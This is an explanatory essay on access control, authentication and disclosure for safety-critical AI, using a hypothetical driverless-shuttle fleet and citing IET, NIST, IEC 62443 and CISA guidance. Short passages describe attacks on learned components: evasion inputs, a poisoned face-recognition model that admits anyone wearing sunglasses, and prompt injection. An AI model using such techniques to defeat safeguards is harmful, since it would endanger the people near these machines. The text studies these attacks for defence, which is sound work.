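# Access control and disclosure limits for safety-critical AI systems in operation

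## The systems, their users and their adversaries

A safety-critical AI system contains a learned component and can kill or injure people if it fails. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include driverless vehicles, as well as train signalling, infusion pumps, factory machine guards and ambulance dispatch software that use machine learning. The operator of such a system has to decide who may use it, how those users prove who they are, what staff may say about it, and how much to publish about how it behaves and where it stops working. Deciding how much to publish is the hardest of these because information that protects people can also help attackers. Publishing that a driverless bus's sensors work poorly in fog would help cyclists keep clear of it, but would also help someone who wants to cause a crash choose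 when to try.

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body for engineers in London, largely favours secrecy. In the IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a working group warned that disclosing a system's expected behaviour, limitations or constraints could let people make it perform unexpectedly. This one-sentence warning applies to nearly every decision an operator makes about information.

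The IET uses "safety-related" for what others call safety-critical. Its subject is functional safety, which it defines, following the general international standard IEC 61508, as the part of a machine's overall safety that depends on its electrical, electronic and programmable systems working correctly. The EU AI Act uses a different test for a "safety component", a term narrowed by amendments in 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI system must now be meant to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety. The European Parliament explained that functions that only assist users or optimise performance do not automatically attract the Act's high-risk duties, so long as their failure endangers nobody. For an operator, the consequences of failure matter more than the software's purpose, so even software that only picks the fastest route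 is safety-critical if it can send a bus down a road the bus cannot handle.

### Forty shuttles

In a hypothetical town, a bus company runs 40 driverless shuttles on public streets. Technicians at the depot plug into the vehicles to clean, calibrate and repair them. Remote assistants in a control room watch the camera feeds and, when a shuttle halts at an obstacle it cannot navigate, approve a way round it. A software supplier trains the driving model and sends updates over the network. The company releases a safety report to the public once a year.

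The shuttles' operating limits are the conditions in which tests have shown the system to work and the constraints on its operation. The shuttles run only on mapped streets, no faster than 30 km/h, and not in thick fog. Engineers call a vehicle's operating limits its operational design domain. The supplier uses a safety manual to tell users the limits within which they can safely use the system.

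A local user, such as a technician, is a person at the machine or its control panel. A remote user is a person or program that acts on the machine over a network, such as the assistants or the supplier's update server. Authentication checks that a user is who or what they claim to be, and authorisation then determines what that user may do. Most operators try to authorise by least privilege, giving each user only the permissions their task needs, so that a technician can recalibrate a camera but not replace the driving model.

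Operating the fleet includes running, supervising, maintaining, modifying and eventually retiring the shuttles. The IET follows IEC 61508 in treating modification and disposal as separate phases. Each phase brings different people into contact with the machine. Maintenance ranges from replacing a sensor to retraining the model, and any change with safety implications needs an impact assessment and then fresh testing, because a retrained model may no longer behave like the one that passed the earlier tests. The IET regards maintenance as potentially high-risk work. A technician can cause harm unintentionally, for instance by downloading a configuration meant for another vehicle. After retirement, a scrapped shuttle may still hold its model, settings and logs, and a second-hand buyer could learn a lot from them about the 39 shuttles still on the road.

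### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers protect three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Information is confidential if only the people entitled to it can read it. Data, software and commands have integrity if nobody has altered them without authority. A system is available if it works when someone needs it.

In an office, confidentiality often comes first because the worst likely event is a leak of customer records. The priorities change when a computer controls heavy machinery. If an outsider reads the shuttles' maintenance schedule, the company faces some brief embarrassment, but if an outsider alters a braking command, or the computer that detects pedestrians stops responding, someone may be hurt within seconds. In its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology (computers that monitor or control physical equipment), the US National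 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that integrity and availability typically come before confidentiality, and that safety comes before all three. The IET likewise puts integrity and availability first in safety applications.

NIST concludes, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." It says access to such machinery should be strict but should not hamper the people who have to work with it. If a shuttle has stopped across the entrance to a fire station and the remote assistant has locked herself out by mistyping a password, the login has worked as designed but made the situation worse. Operators therefore provide emergency access, also called break-glass access, which is a logged way to bypass normal login when delay would be dangerous.

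Confidentiality still matters, because a leaked password or network diagram can help an attacker alter a command. The IET wants confidentiality to prevent unauthorised access and to keep vulnerabilities, especially those that affect safety, from becoming widely known. In both cases, secrecy is a means of protecting the machine's operation and the people near it. A secret that protects neither, and leaves somebody unaware of a danger, is therefore hard to defend by the safety engineers' own ranking.

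### What the IET asks, and the claim behind it

Seventeen named contributors wrote or assisted with the guidance, including engineers from Thales and IBM, a contributor from National Air Traffic Services and former inspectors from Britain's nuclear and workplace-safety regulators. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the British government's defence research laboratory, funded the work, and two of the contributors came from Dstl. The Ministry of Defence also sponsored it, with a disclaimer that the contents do not represent the ministry's views or policy. The IET intended the guidance for non-specialist senior managers. It is neither a law nor a standard, and the IET warns that following it may not be enough to comply with the law. People in regulated industries still consult it. For example, a report on the website of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lists it among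 the technical documents on AI.

The IET asks that only authenticated and authorised users reach the system, "both hands-on and remotely", and that each have only the permissions their role needs. Those who can modify the system should face stronger checks than those who only use it. Access should depend on competence as well as identity, so a technician with a working badge but no training on the new sensors should not get in. There should also be a limit to how much an intruder can learn.

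On speech, the IET is stricter. Everyone who works on the system in operation and maintenance is to treat its details, specification and performance as strictly confidential, with non-disclosure agreements where necessary. The warning about expected behaviour, limitations and constraints comes in the same passage. As an argument for secrecy, it needs four premises:

1. Adversaries do not already have the information.
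2. Publication would give it to them.
3. With it they could cause failures that they could not cause otherwise.
4. Withholding it does less harm than those failures would.

The first premise is doubtful for some of the information the IET has in mind. A system's behaviour depends in part on the rules of the place where it operates, and the IET's examples, the rules of the air and the UK Highway Code, are public. Its example of exploitation is a pedestrian who walks in front of an autonomous car because he knows how the car will react. He could have learned that by briefly watching such cars from the kerb. Learning the exact level of glare at which a shuttle's camera stops detecting a child would take more effort.

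Whether the second premise holds depends on how much detail the operator publishes. A vandal learns very little from a line in the annual report saying that service stops in thick fog. He would learn more from a table of detection rates by sensor, distance and visibility, though he would still have to work out what he could do in the street with those figures.

The IET's wording for the third combines two ways of misusing knowledge. In one, an adversary supplies an input that he knows the model will misread, such as a defaced stop sign, and the system fails when the shuttle drives past it. In the other, he exploits a correct and predictable response, which engineers might call a behaviour vulnerability, without breaking into anything. A shuttle that stops for a man standing in the road is working correctly, even if he is standing there to trap the passengers. "Unexpected performance" describes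 the misread sign well but not the trapped passengers. The supplier can hope to fix the misreading with a better model, but nobody would want to prevent the trap by making the shuttle less likely to stop.

The third premise has decent support for engineering documents. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, lists network diagrams, logic diagrams, schematics and safety-related information as data with lasting value to attackers. This is a good reason to restrict access to the wiring diagrams, but a weaker reason to hide the fact that the shuttles do not run in fog.

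The fourth premise is the most important to the argument but the least supported. "Could lead to" claims only a possibility, and withholding a limit could also lead to harm. Neither of the IET's two passages on the subject cites an incident or an estimate of likelihood, and the IET concedes that in the pedestrian case the impact may be negligible. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), on whose 2022 principles the IET drew, shares the worry but is more cautious about the remedy. In its *Machine learning principles*, the NCSC calls for minimising an adversary's knowledge, but under that heading it asks developers to weigh the benefits of release against its risks. Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a cipher should stay safe when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, gives security engineers an older reason to be cautious about secrecy.

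### Users who must know

The IET writes that it is critical for users to know "what that system can and cannot do", where its designers meant it to operate, and where its behaviour may be unknown, because they may otherwise put themselves or others at risk. It also recommends a safety manual for users who need only the constraints on use. Yet earlier in the same document, the IET asks for strict confidentiality and says that disclosing much the same information might help an attacker.

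The two demands are compatible if the users are a fixed, known group. A chemical plant can train a dozen operators, have them sign agreements and keep the manual in the control room. The shuttle company can do the same with its technicians and remote assistants, but the people its vehicles might hurt include passengers, cyclists and a firefighter who needs to know how to immobilise a shuttle before cutting into it. None of these people will sign an agreement, and most of them are not users. The IET seems aware of the difficulty. It expects AI to be used in mobility aids and other products for assisted living, and it lists as an open legal question how a supplier will give end users the information they need to maintain safety.

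Operators also lack information. CISA advises them to demand explicit details of AI features from their suppliers, and wants suppliers to tell them about any signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. If the supplier applied the IET's confidentiality rule to its own customers, the shuttle company could not write a competent safety manual. One solution is tiered disclosure, which gives different audiences different amounts of detail about the same system. For example, the regulator might receive full test results, while the public receives a plain-language description of the operating limits. This respects the IET's concern without assuming that information must be either secret or published.

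### Three adversaries

How much secrecy achieves, and how much access control achieves, depends on who is attacking.

An intruder with an account is an unauthorized person who has obtained a login, perhaps by tricking a remote assistant into revealing her password. Access control is meant to stop this person. NIST recommends multi-factor authentication for remote access, and separate credentials for the office and control networks so that a password stolen from the billing department does not give access to the vehicles.

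Insiders have legitimate accounts and jobs. Least privilege, logs and a rule that two people must approve dangerous changes limit the damage insiders can do, but they cannot remove the risk, because a technician whose job is to calibrate sensors can calibrate them wrongly. People who label the supplier's training images are also insiders, even if they never visit the depot, because their labels affect how the shuttles behave. The NCSC suggests splitting a dataset so that no single labeller has access to all of it. Permission systems cannot stop insiders from sharing what they remember, which is why the IET turns to non-disclosure agreements. However, it would be a serious mistake to treat a technician as an adversary for telling the regulator that the brakes are failing. She may be making a protected disclosure, which is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law shields from retaliation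 and from confidentiality agreements.

An outsider can attack a system through its inputs without ever logging in. The NCSC describes evasion attacks, in which someone gives a model an input designed to make it fail, and the IET includes a defaced road sign in its diagram of threats. Access control does little against such attacks, since a shuttle has to take in light from everyone on the street. CISA says that access control, auditing and encryption still apply to AI systems, but that these systems also face additional attacks, such as prompt injection, where text that a language model reads acts as an instruction. Defences against the outsider include filters that keep intense light out of a camera and fixed rules that override the model when it goes outside safe limits.

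What an attacker knows matters a great deal. White-box knowledge is full knowledge of a model's internals, and black-box knowledge covers only its inputs and outputs. A man at the roadside starts with only limited black-box knowledge, from watching the shuttles. The IET's warning about publication applies mainly to him, because an intruder in the control system or a technician with the manual already has better sources than the annual safety report.

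## Assigning permissions and authenticating users at the machine

Before an operator can decide who gets access to a machine, it needs a list of what people can do with that access. In the shuttle fleet, seven actions cover nearly everything: viewing a shuttle's status and camera feeds, commanding it (for example, by approving a way round an obstacle), overriding its software when it refuses to move, stopping it, changing its settings, updating its driving model, and reading its logs. Some of these are far more dangerous in the wrong hands than others. A bad command affects one shuttle for a few seconds, usually while someone is watching, whereas a bad model update affects all 40, and the fault might not show until the first heavy rain.

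The company then assigns people to roles and attaches permissions to each role. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, part of Special Publication 800-63-4, explains how to judge how much damage each role could do. The organisation imagines an intruder with each group's permissions and rates the harm as low, moderate or high. In NIST's example of a water treatment works, the organisation rates technicians, auditors and system administrators separately, and the people at risk include citizens who drink the water but never log in. For the shuttles, those people are passengers, pedestrians and cyclists.

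Under least privilege, the company might assign the permissions below. Every employee carries a smart card that works only with a PIN. A release engineer prepares new versions of the driving model for the fleet, and a safety engineer checks them.

| Action | Who may do it | Limits | Login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Anyone on board, any control-room staff | Controlled halt only; passengers cannot restart the shuttle | None |
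| View | Remote assistant, technician, shift supervisor | Assistants see the shuttles assigned to them, technicians the one in their bay, supervisors the fleet | Card and PIN once a shift |
| Command | Remote assistant | Approve a route within the operating limits | Card and PIN once a shift |
| Override | Shift supervisor | One shuttle, at walking pace, for ten minutes | Card and PIN each time |
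| Change settings | Technician certified on that equipment | Calibration only, with the shuttle parked in the technician's bay | Card and PIN each time |
| Update the model or the operating limits | Release engineer and safety engineer together | Tested versions only | Both cards and PINs each time |
| Read logs | Safety engineer, auditor | Nobody can edit or delete entries | Card and PIN once a shift |

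The "settings" category needs splitting because some settings are much more dangerous than they look. Recalibrating a camera is routine, but raising the speed cap changes the operating limits, so it belongs with model updates. The IET wants date, time and position data protected at an appropriate privilege level, since a system that relies on them cannot work correctly if anyone can change them. An incorrect clock can also put log entries in the wrong order and help an intruder avoid an audit, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), a report from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body.

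Least privilege applies to software as well as people. ETSI recommends that each process on an AI computing platform run with only the permissions it needs, and never with full administrator rights. The supplier's sessions and any software agents therefore need their own entries in the company's records, as employees do.

### Two people for the riskiest changes

Separating duties means dividing a dangerous task so that no one can complete it alone. The release engineer can prepare a model but cannot approve it. The administrator who creates accounts should not be able to grant themselves new permissions, and nobody should be the only reviewer of logs of their own actions. According to ETSI, access controls should limit what even administrators can do to the logs, and the logs should record AI-specific events such as changes to model parameters and deletions of model files.

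The two-person rule is less common in industrial products than one might expect. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Industrial communication networks* (2013) sets out IEC 62443-3-3, the main security standard for industrial control systems. The standard requires systems to support dual approval only at the highest of its four security levels. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, a conformity table for the WinCC OA control-system software, lists dual approval as "Fail" under the companion standard for components. An operator who wants the rule may have to enforce it outside the product, for instance by requiring two signatures on every model file before a shuttle will install it.

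A second approver adds little protection if they approve every request without checking it. The safety engineer should have a separate check to do, such as confirming that the file being released is the one that passed the tests. Requiring a second approval also takes time, so it suits planned changes but is dangerous for urgent ones. A remote assistant who needs a colleague's approval to stop a shuttle may get it too late.

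### Competence as a condition of access

A card and PIN can confirm a technician's identity, but not her ability to tell a misaligned camera from a dirty one. That ability matters more with a learned component than with older machinery. A worn relay usually fails in a traceable way, whereas a driving model with a badly calibrated camera may keep producing plausible but slightly wrong outputs. The IET argues that a user who can recognise a malfunction is better able to judge the system's output.

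The IET suggests a competency management scheme, which sets out the skills each task needs, the evidence that proves them and how the employer will monitor them. The depth of knowledge needed depends on the role, so a remote assistant may need only the safety manual, while the safety engineer needs to understand the assurance case (the argument and evidence that the system is safe) and the assumptions behind the model.

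The company can enforce the scheme by linking training records to the login system. If a technician's certificate for a new sensor lapses, her card no longer lets her make changes to that sensor. Model updates can also make training obsolete, so when a new version behaves differently at roadworks, the remote assistants need retraining before they approve routes there. But a lapsed certificate should not take away a person's ability to view or stop a shuttle, because a clerical error at night could then leave nobody able to deal with a fault.

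The IET justifies stricter checks on people who modify the system by saying they are key to keeping it confidential, but protecting its integrity is a better reason. A technician's mistake stays in the vehicle after she finishes work, whereas a remote assistant's mistake is visible on her screen and ends when the shuttle moves on.

### Leavers and old accounts

When a technician resigns, the company should disable her card on the day her access ends, or sooner if she is leaving after a dispute. It can do this easily only if it knows which credentials she holds. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the volume of SP 800-63-4 on authentication, requires the organisation managing accounts to record every authenticator (such as a card or password) attached to each account, and to be able to invalidate an authenticator immediately after it is reported lost or stolen.

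Shared passwords make departures much harder to handle, because the company has to change the password for everyone each time one person leaves. Job changes within the company are easier to overlook. A technician who becomes a remote assistant, and later a supervisor, may keep all three sets of permissions unless somebody removes the old ones. By then she may be able to do alone what the company had divided among three people. Setting each permission to expire on a fixed date unless a manager renews it catches most of these cases, including contractors whom nobody remembered to remove.

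IEC 62443-3-3 requires that operators be able to remove unused default accounts that came with the equipment, and it treats changing default passwords as essential. If a manufacturer builds the same secret key into all 40 shuttles, someone who extracts it from a scrapped one can open the other 39. The company also couldn't use the key to identify the person using it, because the key authenticates only the vehicle model.

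### Passwords, cards and faces

An authentication factor is something a person knows (such as a password), has (such as a card), or is (such as a fingerprint). NIST combines these factors into three authentication assurance levels (AALs), which differ in how confident a service can be that the right person is logging in.

| Level | What the user must prove | Longest session | Longest idle period |
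|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | One factor, such as a password | 30 days | No limit required |
| AAL2 | Two different factors, with a phishing-resistant option available | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| AAL3 | Two different factors, including a cryptographic key that cannot leave its device; always phishing-resistant | 12 hours | 15 minutes |

A login is phishing-resistant if an impostor website cannot capture anything useful from it, even when the user is fooled. Only the 12-hour time limit at AAL3 is mandatory; the other time limits are recommendations.

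These NIST rules cover logins over a network and exclude physical access to places such as buildings. They apply to a depot terminal that checks a technician's card with the company's server but not to a keypad on a shuttle's door, though the reasoning about authentication factors still applies there.

The company should choose authentication levels by the harm ratings rather than by NIST's descriptions of each level's typical users, which are based mainly on the information those users can see or change. In those descriptions, AAL1 suits services that show users no personal information, and AAL3 suits access to highly sensitive records or privileged accounts. Read literally, they would put a technician who sees no personal data at AAL1, even though she could misalign a camera and cause a collision. Under the harm ratings, settings, overrides and model updates would need AAL3, and viewing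 and routine commands would need at least AAL2. A smart card that holds a non-copyable key and needs a PIN can meet AAL3, so one card can serve every role. The company can require the card once a shift or before every action, depending on the risk.

Passwords work poorly at the machine. NIST requires at least 15 characters for a password used alone and eight for one used with another factor. Typing 15 characters on a wet touchscreen in work gloves is slow, and people will write the password on the panel. The standards also conflict on password changes. NIST forbids forced periodic changes unless there is evidence of a compromise, while IEC 62443-3-3 restricts password lifetimes at its higher security levels, as listed in O'Reilly's *Appendix 5 Additions to the IEC 62433 Standard*. Cards avoid most of this conflict. Because a card must stop working after ten wrong tries in a row, its PIN can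 be as short as four digits, though NIST prefers six.

Fingerprints and faces are quick to check, but NIST accepts them only alongside a physical authenticator. They are not secrets, since anyone can photograph a face, and comparing them gives only a probability of a match. NIST requires a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better and recommends that the system reject the right person less than 5% of the time. Users must always have another way to authenticate, which matters in a depot, where greasy hands can make fingerprint readers fail.

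A face-recognition lock also adds another learned component that an attacker could target. The IET describes a case in which someone alters the training data so that the model associates sunglasses with a feature it recognises, which lets an unauthorised person into a hazardous facility.

IEC 62443-3-3 has weaker authentication requirements for users at the machine than NIST's upper levels. At its first security level, the control system must identify and authenticate all users, local or remote, but it can do so by role. The second level requires it to identify each person individually. The third adds multi-factor authentication for access over untrusted networks, and only the fourth extends this to every network. The lower levels are reasonable in a plant where a stranger would have to get past fences, guards and locked control rooms to reach the panel, but a shuttle parked at a bus stop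 has none of these protections.

The standard also gives little indication of how quickly an operator can meet it. Control systems can run for more than 20 years, and IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2024) acknowledges that security programmes for most older ones meet only some of its requirements. The shuttle company may have new vehicles and a 15-year-old charging controller with one shared password. Until it replaces the controller, a locked cabinet and a sign-out sheet are probably its best options.

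### Shared stations, service ports and unattended machines

Office login rules work badly in control rooms. Under AAL3's recommended 15-minute inactivity limit, a remote assistant who watched her screens without any input would be logged out, perhaps just as a shuttle stopped in traffic. IEC 62443-3-3 therefore allows control rooms to identify operators by role or workstation, relies partly on physical security, and makes exceptions to automatic screen locks where operators must respond immediately.

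The drawback is that the log records that workstation 4 approved a route, but not who was sitting there. The company can avoid this by leaving the screens and stop button live throughout the shift but requiring each assistant to keep her own card in the reader to issue commands. When she takes her card out for lunch, the station can still show and stop shuttles but cannot direct them. She could still lend a colleague her card and PIN. NIST concedes that very few technical controls can detect or prevent deliberate sharing, so the company has to make logging in quick enough that nobody is tempted to share.

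Technicians service the machine through ports that ordinary users don't need. ETSI warns that an intruder could use physical interfaces such as USB and JTAG (a port for testing circuit boards) to read configuration data and take control of an AI platform. It recommends that manufacturers disable external ports after production or restrict them to authorised users and maintenance engineers. ETSI's framework is mainly for data centres and local computing sites, but ETSI says it can also serve as a reference for embedded devices. Permanently disabling every port on a shuttle would slow repairs and might force the company to replace parts that a technician could have fixed. It would be better to put the port behind a locked panel, require the technician's card, and keep the port switched off while the shuttle carries passengers.

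Most of the time a shuttle has no operator on board. The IET says such machines may need more protection than conventional ones: physical protection against theft and tampering when idle, barriers to outside access, and authentication of every change. The person at the machine is usually a stranger, so the shuttle should treat anyone without a card as a passenger.

Checking cards becomes harder when a shuttle loses its network connection. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment to the IEC component standard, allows a device without its own list of users to meet the requirements by relying on a system-wide login service. A shuttle stranded in an underpass cannot reach that service. If it stores a list of valid cards and refreshes the list daily, a technician can still log in, but a card cancelled in the morning may work until that night. This risk seems acceptable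 for calibration and recovery, but not for model updates, which can wait for a connection.

### Why anyone can stop the shuttle

The stop control is an exception to the usual rule that only authenticated users may act. A passenger who sees a child's coat caught in the door has no card and no time to find someone with one. Pranksters will sometimes delay a shuttle if anyone can press the button, but someone may die if only staff can. IEC 62443-3-3 similarly states that authentication should not hinder emergency actions.

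Unlike stopping a shuttle, restarting it should wait until a remote assistant or technician has checked why it stopped. Otherwise a passenger could press the stop button, change his mind and restart the shuttle with a coat still caught in the door. A stop button that anyone can use also makes sense only where standing still is fairly safe. On an infusion pump delivering a drug that a patient cannot do without, such a button needs a loud alarm and a nurse close by. A shuttle should not halt on a level crossing if it can clear the crossing first, so its button should request a controlled halt at the nearest safe place rather than cut the power.

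### When a lockout is more dangerous than a guess

Login systems usually limit guessing by refusing further attempts after several failures. NIST asks organisations to assess the risks that the identity system itself creates, and a lockout at a control panel is a good example of such a risk.

Suppose an alarm needs a response within 120 seconds and logging in takes 15. An operator who mistypes her password once and tries again has 90 seconds left to deal with the problem. If the system instead locks her out for 15 minutes, she can't respond in time. For this reason, IEC 62443-3-3 calls for exceptions to login limits at workstations where operators must respond immediately.

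The company could replace the lockout with a short delay, allowing one attempt every 10 seconds. An operator who mistypes would hardly notice. But a four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, so an intruder could try them all in about 28 hours, and would on average succeed in half that time. If a shuttle stands unattended from 6 p.m. on Friday to 6 a.m. on Monday, the intruder has 60 hours. Trying every six-digit PIN would take up to 116 days, though many people choose obvious numbers that an intruder would try first.

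Requiring a card as well as a PIN solves most of the problem. An intruder without a card cannot try any PINs, and one who steals a card gets ten tries before it stops working. If the owner chose the PIN at random, the thief has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it if it has four digits and a 1 in 100,000 chance if it has six. The lockout disables one card instead of the whole station, so colleagues can still use their cards. A malicious visitor also cannot lock everyone out by typing nonsense, as he easily could if the panel counted the failures.

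NIST generally requires a service to disable an authenticator after no more than 100 consecutive failed attempts. It suggests delays that increase from 30 seconds to an hour as one way to keep attackers from locking out legitimate users. A single 30-second delay would fit within the 120-second alarm, but an hour-long delay would not.

### Emergency access

Sometimes the right person is present but lacks the permission she needs. Suppose a shuttle stops across a tram line because its sensors misread a plastic bag, and a tram is due in three minutes. The operator on duty cannot override the software because only the shift supervisor has permission, and he has left the room.

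For emergency access, the remote assistant presses a marked button and confirms the shuttle's number. She then receives the supervisor's override for that vehicle for ten minutes, limited to walking pace. Her card is already in the reader, so this takes a few seconds. The system alerts the supervisor, saves the camera feeds and records her commands. She types her reason after moving the shuttle clear, because she does not have time to explain first. IEC 62443-3-3 includes a similar mechanism at its third level, which lets a supervisor override a user's permissions for a set time or sequence of events.

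The ten-minute override should not let her change the operating limits, install a model, create accounts or delete logs. None of these would clear the tram line, and an insider could use any of them to do lasting damage or hide what he had done. The company can deal with a faulty model by stopping the fleet, so that case does not justify an exception.

Emergency access also has to work when the login system itself has failed. The company could keep a spare card in a sealed cabinet at the depot, with an alarm on the door, and replace the card after every use. It should send its logs to a separate system, as ETSI recommends, so that someone with emergency access to a shuttle cannot alter the record of what they did.

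Somebody who was not on shift should review each use of the supervisor's override by the next working day, comparing the stated reason with the camera feeds. If the assistant's judgement was reasonable, she should face no penalty even if the tram turned out to be late, or the next assistant will hesitate. Frequent use suggests a problem with the permissions rather than the staff. If assistants need the override every week, the company should either give them a limited version of it or find out why the shuttles keep stopping for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

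## Authenticating remote users and their commands

The depot's fence, the locked service port and colleagues who would notice a stranger protect the shuttles from someone standing beside them, but not from someone connecting over a network. A remote attacker can use a stolen password from anywhere.

A remote account can also reach far more machines. A technician misaligning the cameras on all 40 shuttles by hand would need nearly seven hours at ten minutes each, and somebody would probably question him. A remote account with the same permission could do it in seconds. This is a good reason to keep calibration local and to cap how many shuttles any remote account can affect at once.

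Remote users also see only what the machine sends them, so someone who can falsify the display can mislead them, whereas a person on site can look at the machine itself. The link to the machine can also fail.

### What the water attacks exploited

Attacks on American water systems in 2026 show what can happen when remote access has almost no protection. The attackers targeted programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run pumps and valves by following rules an engineer wrote. PLCs are not AI systems, but operators often connect AI systems to them, and the shuttle company's old charging controller may well be a PLC.

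Water utilities in at least seven states have reported cyber incidents since 27 July, according to a notice from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, and some of the attacks degraded water operations. Municipal Sewer & Water's *Cyberattacks Target Water Systems in Multiple States* (2026) reports that attackers targeted more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota and nine in Michigan. State officials said the drinking water remained safe. But according to an email quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), attackers had changed passwords to lock operators out, which led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Both accounts could be true, since utilities often issue such notices as a precaution.

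Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the Minnesota attacks and earlier ones in March targeted small utilities whose controllers were exposed to the internet and still had default passwords. Many of the attackers therefore probably did not need to steal a password. The EPA had already urged utilities to reduce internet exposure, replace default passwords and require multi-factor authentication for remote access.

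The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a related advisory issued with six other agencies in April and updated in July, reports that attackers connected to misconfigured controllers using the manufacturers' own programming software. They copied the controllers' programs, altered them and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so that a plant could become unsafe without alerting anyone. At one site the altered program kept the process running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits, so an operator monitoring it remotely might have seen nothing wrong.

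The FBI advises turning a physical switch on one manufacturer's controllers to its "run" position, which blocks changes to the program over the network. A remote attacker cannot turn the switch back. The shuttles could have a similar switch for their safety settings.

The advisory attributes that campaign to Iranian-affiliated attackers. When PBS News published *What we know about the cyberattacks on water systems in 7 states*, federal authorities had not attributed the late-July wave, though a former FBI official told PBS she would be shocked if Iran was not responsible.

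In August 2026, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, a joint advisory led by the US National Security Agency, warned of a threat to another family of conventional controllers, including models built for safety functions. The attackers used AI to write attack scripts from public information about the controllers, and disguised the scripts as monitoring tools. The agencies think the activity is probably reconnaissance for later disruption. They recommend patching the controllers, taking them off the internet, setting passwords, requiring multi-factor authentication for remote access and watching for changes outside planned maintenance. They do not suggest trying to make the public information secret again.

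These cases are good evidence of the harm that a lack of controls can cause, but the evidence they provide on how well stronger controls work is weak. None of the accounts describes attackers defeating multi-factor authentication or a properly managed gateway.

### One command, from login to wheels

Recent American guidance on industrial systems follows an approach called zero trust, in which operators do not trust a user or device just because it is already on the network, and plan as though an intruder were inside. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), written with four other departments and agencies, supports the approach but warns that copying office security wholesale into industrial systems is neither reasonable nor feasible.

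The NSA followed on 8 October with *Hardening Department of War Critical Operational Technology Environments with Zero Trust Principles*. It is mainly for military and national security networks, though the NSA says it also applies to people protecting civilian infrastructure. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, the NSA acknowledges that older equipment may not support the controls used in offices, and its announcement sets no deadline. ExecutiveGov reports that the document calls for continuous verification of users, devices, workflows and communications. For the shuttle company, this means checking each command as well as each login.

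Suppose shuttle 17 stops behind a delivery van and sends a request for help. The remote assistant has put her card in the reader and entered her PIN. Her computer connects to the shuttle through an intermediary host, often called a jump host, a tightly secured computer that every remote session has to pass through. CISA strongly recommends one, with multi-factor authentication, regular patching and continuous monitoring. The host is especially useful for old equipment, such as a charging controller that cannot check cards, because the host can check them instead. It is also an obvious target for attackers and a single point of failure, so the company needs a spare.

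The host opens a session that covers only shuttle 17 and ends when the shuttle has passed the van or after five minutes. Someone who takes over the session gets one shuttle for a few minutes rather than the whole fleet for a shift. CISA recommends granting powerful access only when someone needs it and for a limited time, but warns that staff will find unofficial workarounds if access doesn't arrive promptly. The shuttle's request for help can open the session automatically, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for permission.

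The shuttle and the control centre then prove their identities to each other, which is called mutual authentication. Without both proofs, an impostor could pose as shuttle 17 and show the assistant false pictures, or pose as the control centre and send the shuttle commands. Each side has a secret key and a certificate, a signed digital document that links the key to its owner.

Certificates expire, and one forgotten renewal could cut off the whole fleet. Partly for this reason, CISA considers signing messages inside a control network generally safer than encrypting them, since operations can continue after a certificate expires if the messages are still readable. But it wants encryption for data crossing outside networks such as a telecom company's, and the shuttles use a mobile network. The company therefore needs both signing and encryption, and should renew certificates weeks early. If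 the control centre's certificate still lapses, the shuttles could go on accepting its requests to stop while refusing new routes. If a certificate has been revoked, the shuttles should accept nothing signed with its key, because somebody has decided that the key is no longer safe.

The assistant now approves a route around the van. Her command carries a digital signature, which shows that it came from the control centre and that nobody has altered it, but not that it is new. In a replay attack, someone who recorded yesterday's approval sends it again today, with the signature still valid.

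To prevent this, the shuttle can attach a fresh random number to each picture it sends. The approval must include the number from the latest picture on the assistant's screen, and the shuttle accepts each number only once and only within two seconds of sending it. Yesterday's recording fails because its number is out of date. The shuttle can measure the two seconds with its own timer, so an attacker gains nothing by tampering with the network clock. The limit also blocks genuine commands that arrive too late. A cyclist riding at 20 km/h covers about 11 metres in two seconds, so a gap that was clear in an older picture may no longer be clear.

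A new and correctly signed command can still be wrong. The assistant may have missed a child behind the van, or someone may have stolen her card and PIN. The shuttle should therefore treat the approved route as a proposal and check that its doors are closed, the route stays within the operating limits, and the sensors show a clear path. If any check fails, the shuttle stays where it is and reports the reason to the assistant.

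This check should use fixed rules and run on a computer that no remote session can change. The attackers in the FBI's advisory could disable shutdown logic because they reached it through the same connection as everything else. CISA recommends separating control systems from safety systems for much the same reason. The check depends on accurate sensors, so the supervisor still needs the limited override.

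The shuttle and the control centre each log the assistant's identity, her command, the state of the shuttle and the outcome. CISA wants privileged sessions recorded, and logs sent out of the control network over a path that nobody can use to get back in. The company should also log refused commands, because a burst of them carrying old random numbers would suggest that someone is replaying recorded commands.

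### When the link or the login service fails

CISA advises operators to design each part of a control network so that it can keep its critical functions running without outside help. A shuttle that relied on the control room for braking could not do this, but one that relies on it only for advice can do quite a lot alone, as the table shows.

| What has failed | What the shuttle does | What people can still do |
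|---|---|---|
| Link, while the shuttle is driving | Continues to the next stop, within its operating limits, and waits there | Passengers can stop it and get out |
| Link, while the shuttle is waiting for help | Stays put with its hazard lights on; sends no one round the obstacle | A technician goes to it with a card |
| Login service only | Drives normally | Assistants already logged in keep working; new logins use a stored list; updates wait |
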